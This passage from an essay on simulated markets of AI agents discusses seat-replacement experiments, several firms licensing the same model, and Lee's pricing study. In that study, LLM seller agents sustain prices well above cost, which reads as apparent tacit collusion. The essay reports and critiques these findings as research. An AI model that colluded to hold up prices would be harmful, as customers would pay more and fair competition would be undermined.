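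Replacing only one agent at a time can isolate that agent's effect. *Social Priors* (2026) put a model trained to be prosocial or antisocial in the fifth seat of the GovSim fishery and kept the same model in the other four. A fuller test would do this in every seat, with models from several developers.

Copies are also realistic, since many companies may license the same model. Ten freight companies using the same model might behave alike whoever owned them, and an observer could take this as evidence of competitive pressure. The process would be agnostic about the companies but not about the model, and it might change for all ten when the developer updated the model.

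### What a few hundred rounds leave out

Simulated markets are becoming more detailed. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents, and how well customers do depends on the model. Still, *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly begun to apply economists' ideas about market entry and dominance to markets of AI agents.

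Lee's market had the same four sellers throughout. High prices could not attract a fifth, and no seller could go bankrupt. In 2 of the 20 all-GPT markets, the average price ended below cost. Real companies would have changed their software or closed at that point. Sellers that kept prices high could not be fined by a regulator or sued by customers. The sellers had little chance to adapt, because each saw only the last 20 rounds and its own two short notes. Real companies adapt over many years by retraining staff, changing suppliers and lobbying for new laws.

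These omissions could affect the results in either direction. Entry might break up collusion that looks stable in the laboratory, and years of competition might eliminate restrained agents that do well for 200 rounds. Four Claude sellers might be charging 1.91, for example, when a company using DeepSeek enters the market. When Lee combined two sellers of each kind, the average price was 1.56 and the DeepSeek sellers earned more, so the newcomer might well profit by undercutting the others. Some of the original companies might then switch to DeepSeek, and others might persuade the newcomer to raise its price or ask a court to stop it. After several such changes, the market might contain none of the software it started with, and an experiment with a fixed set of sellers can't show where prices would settle.
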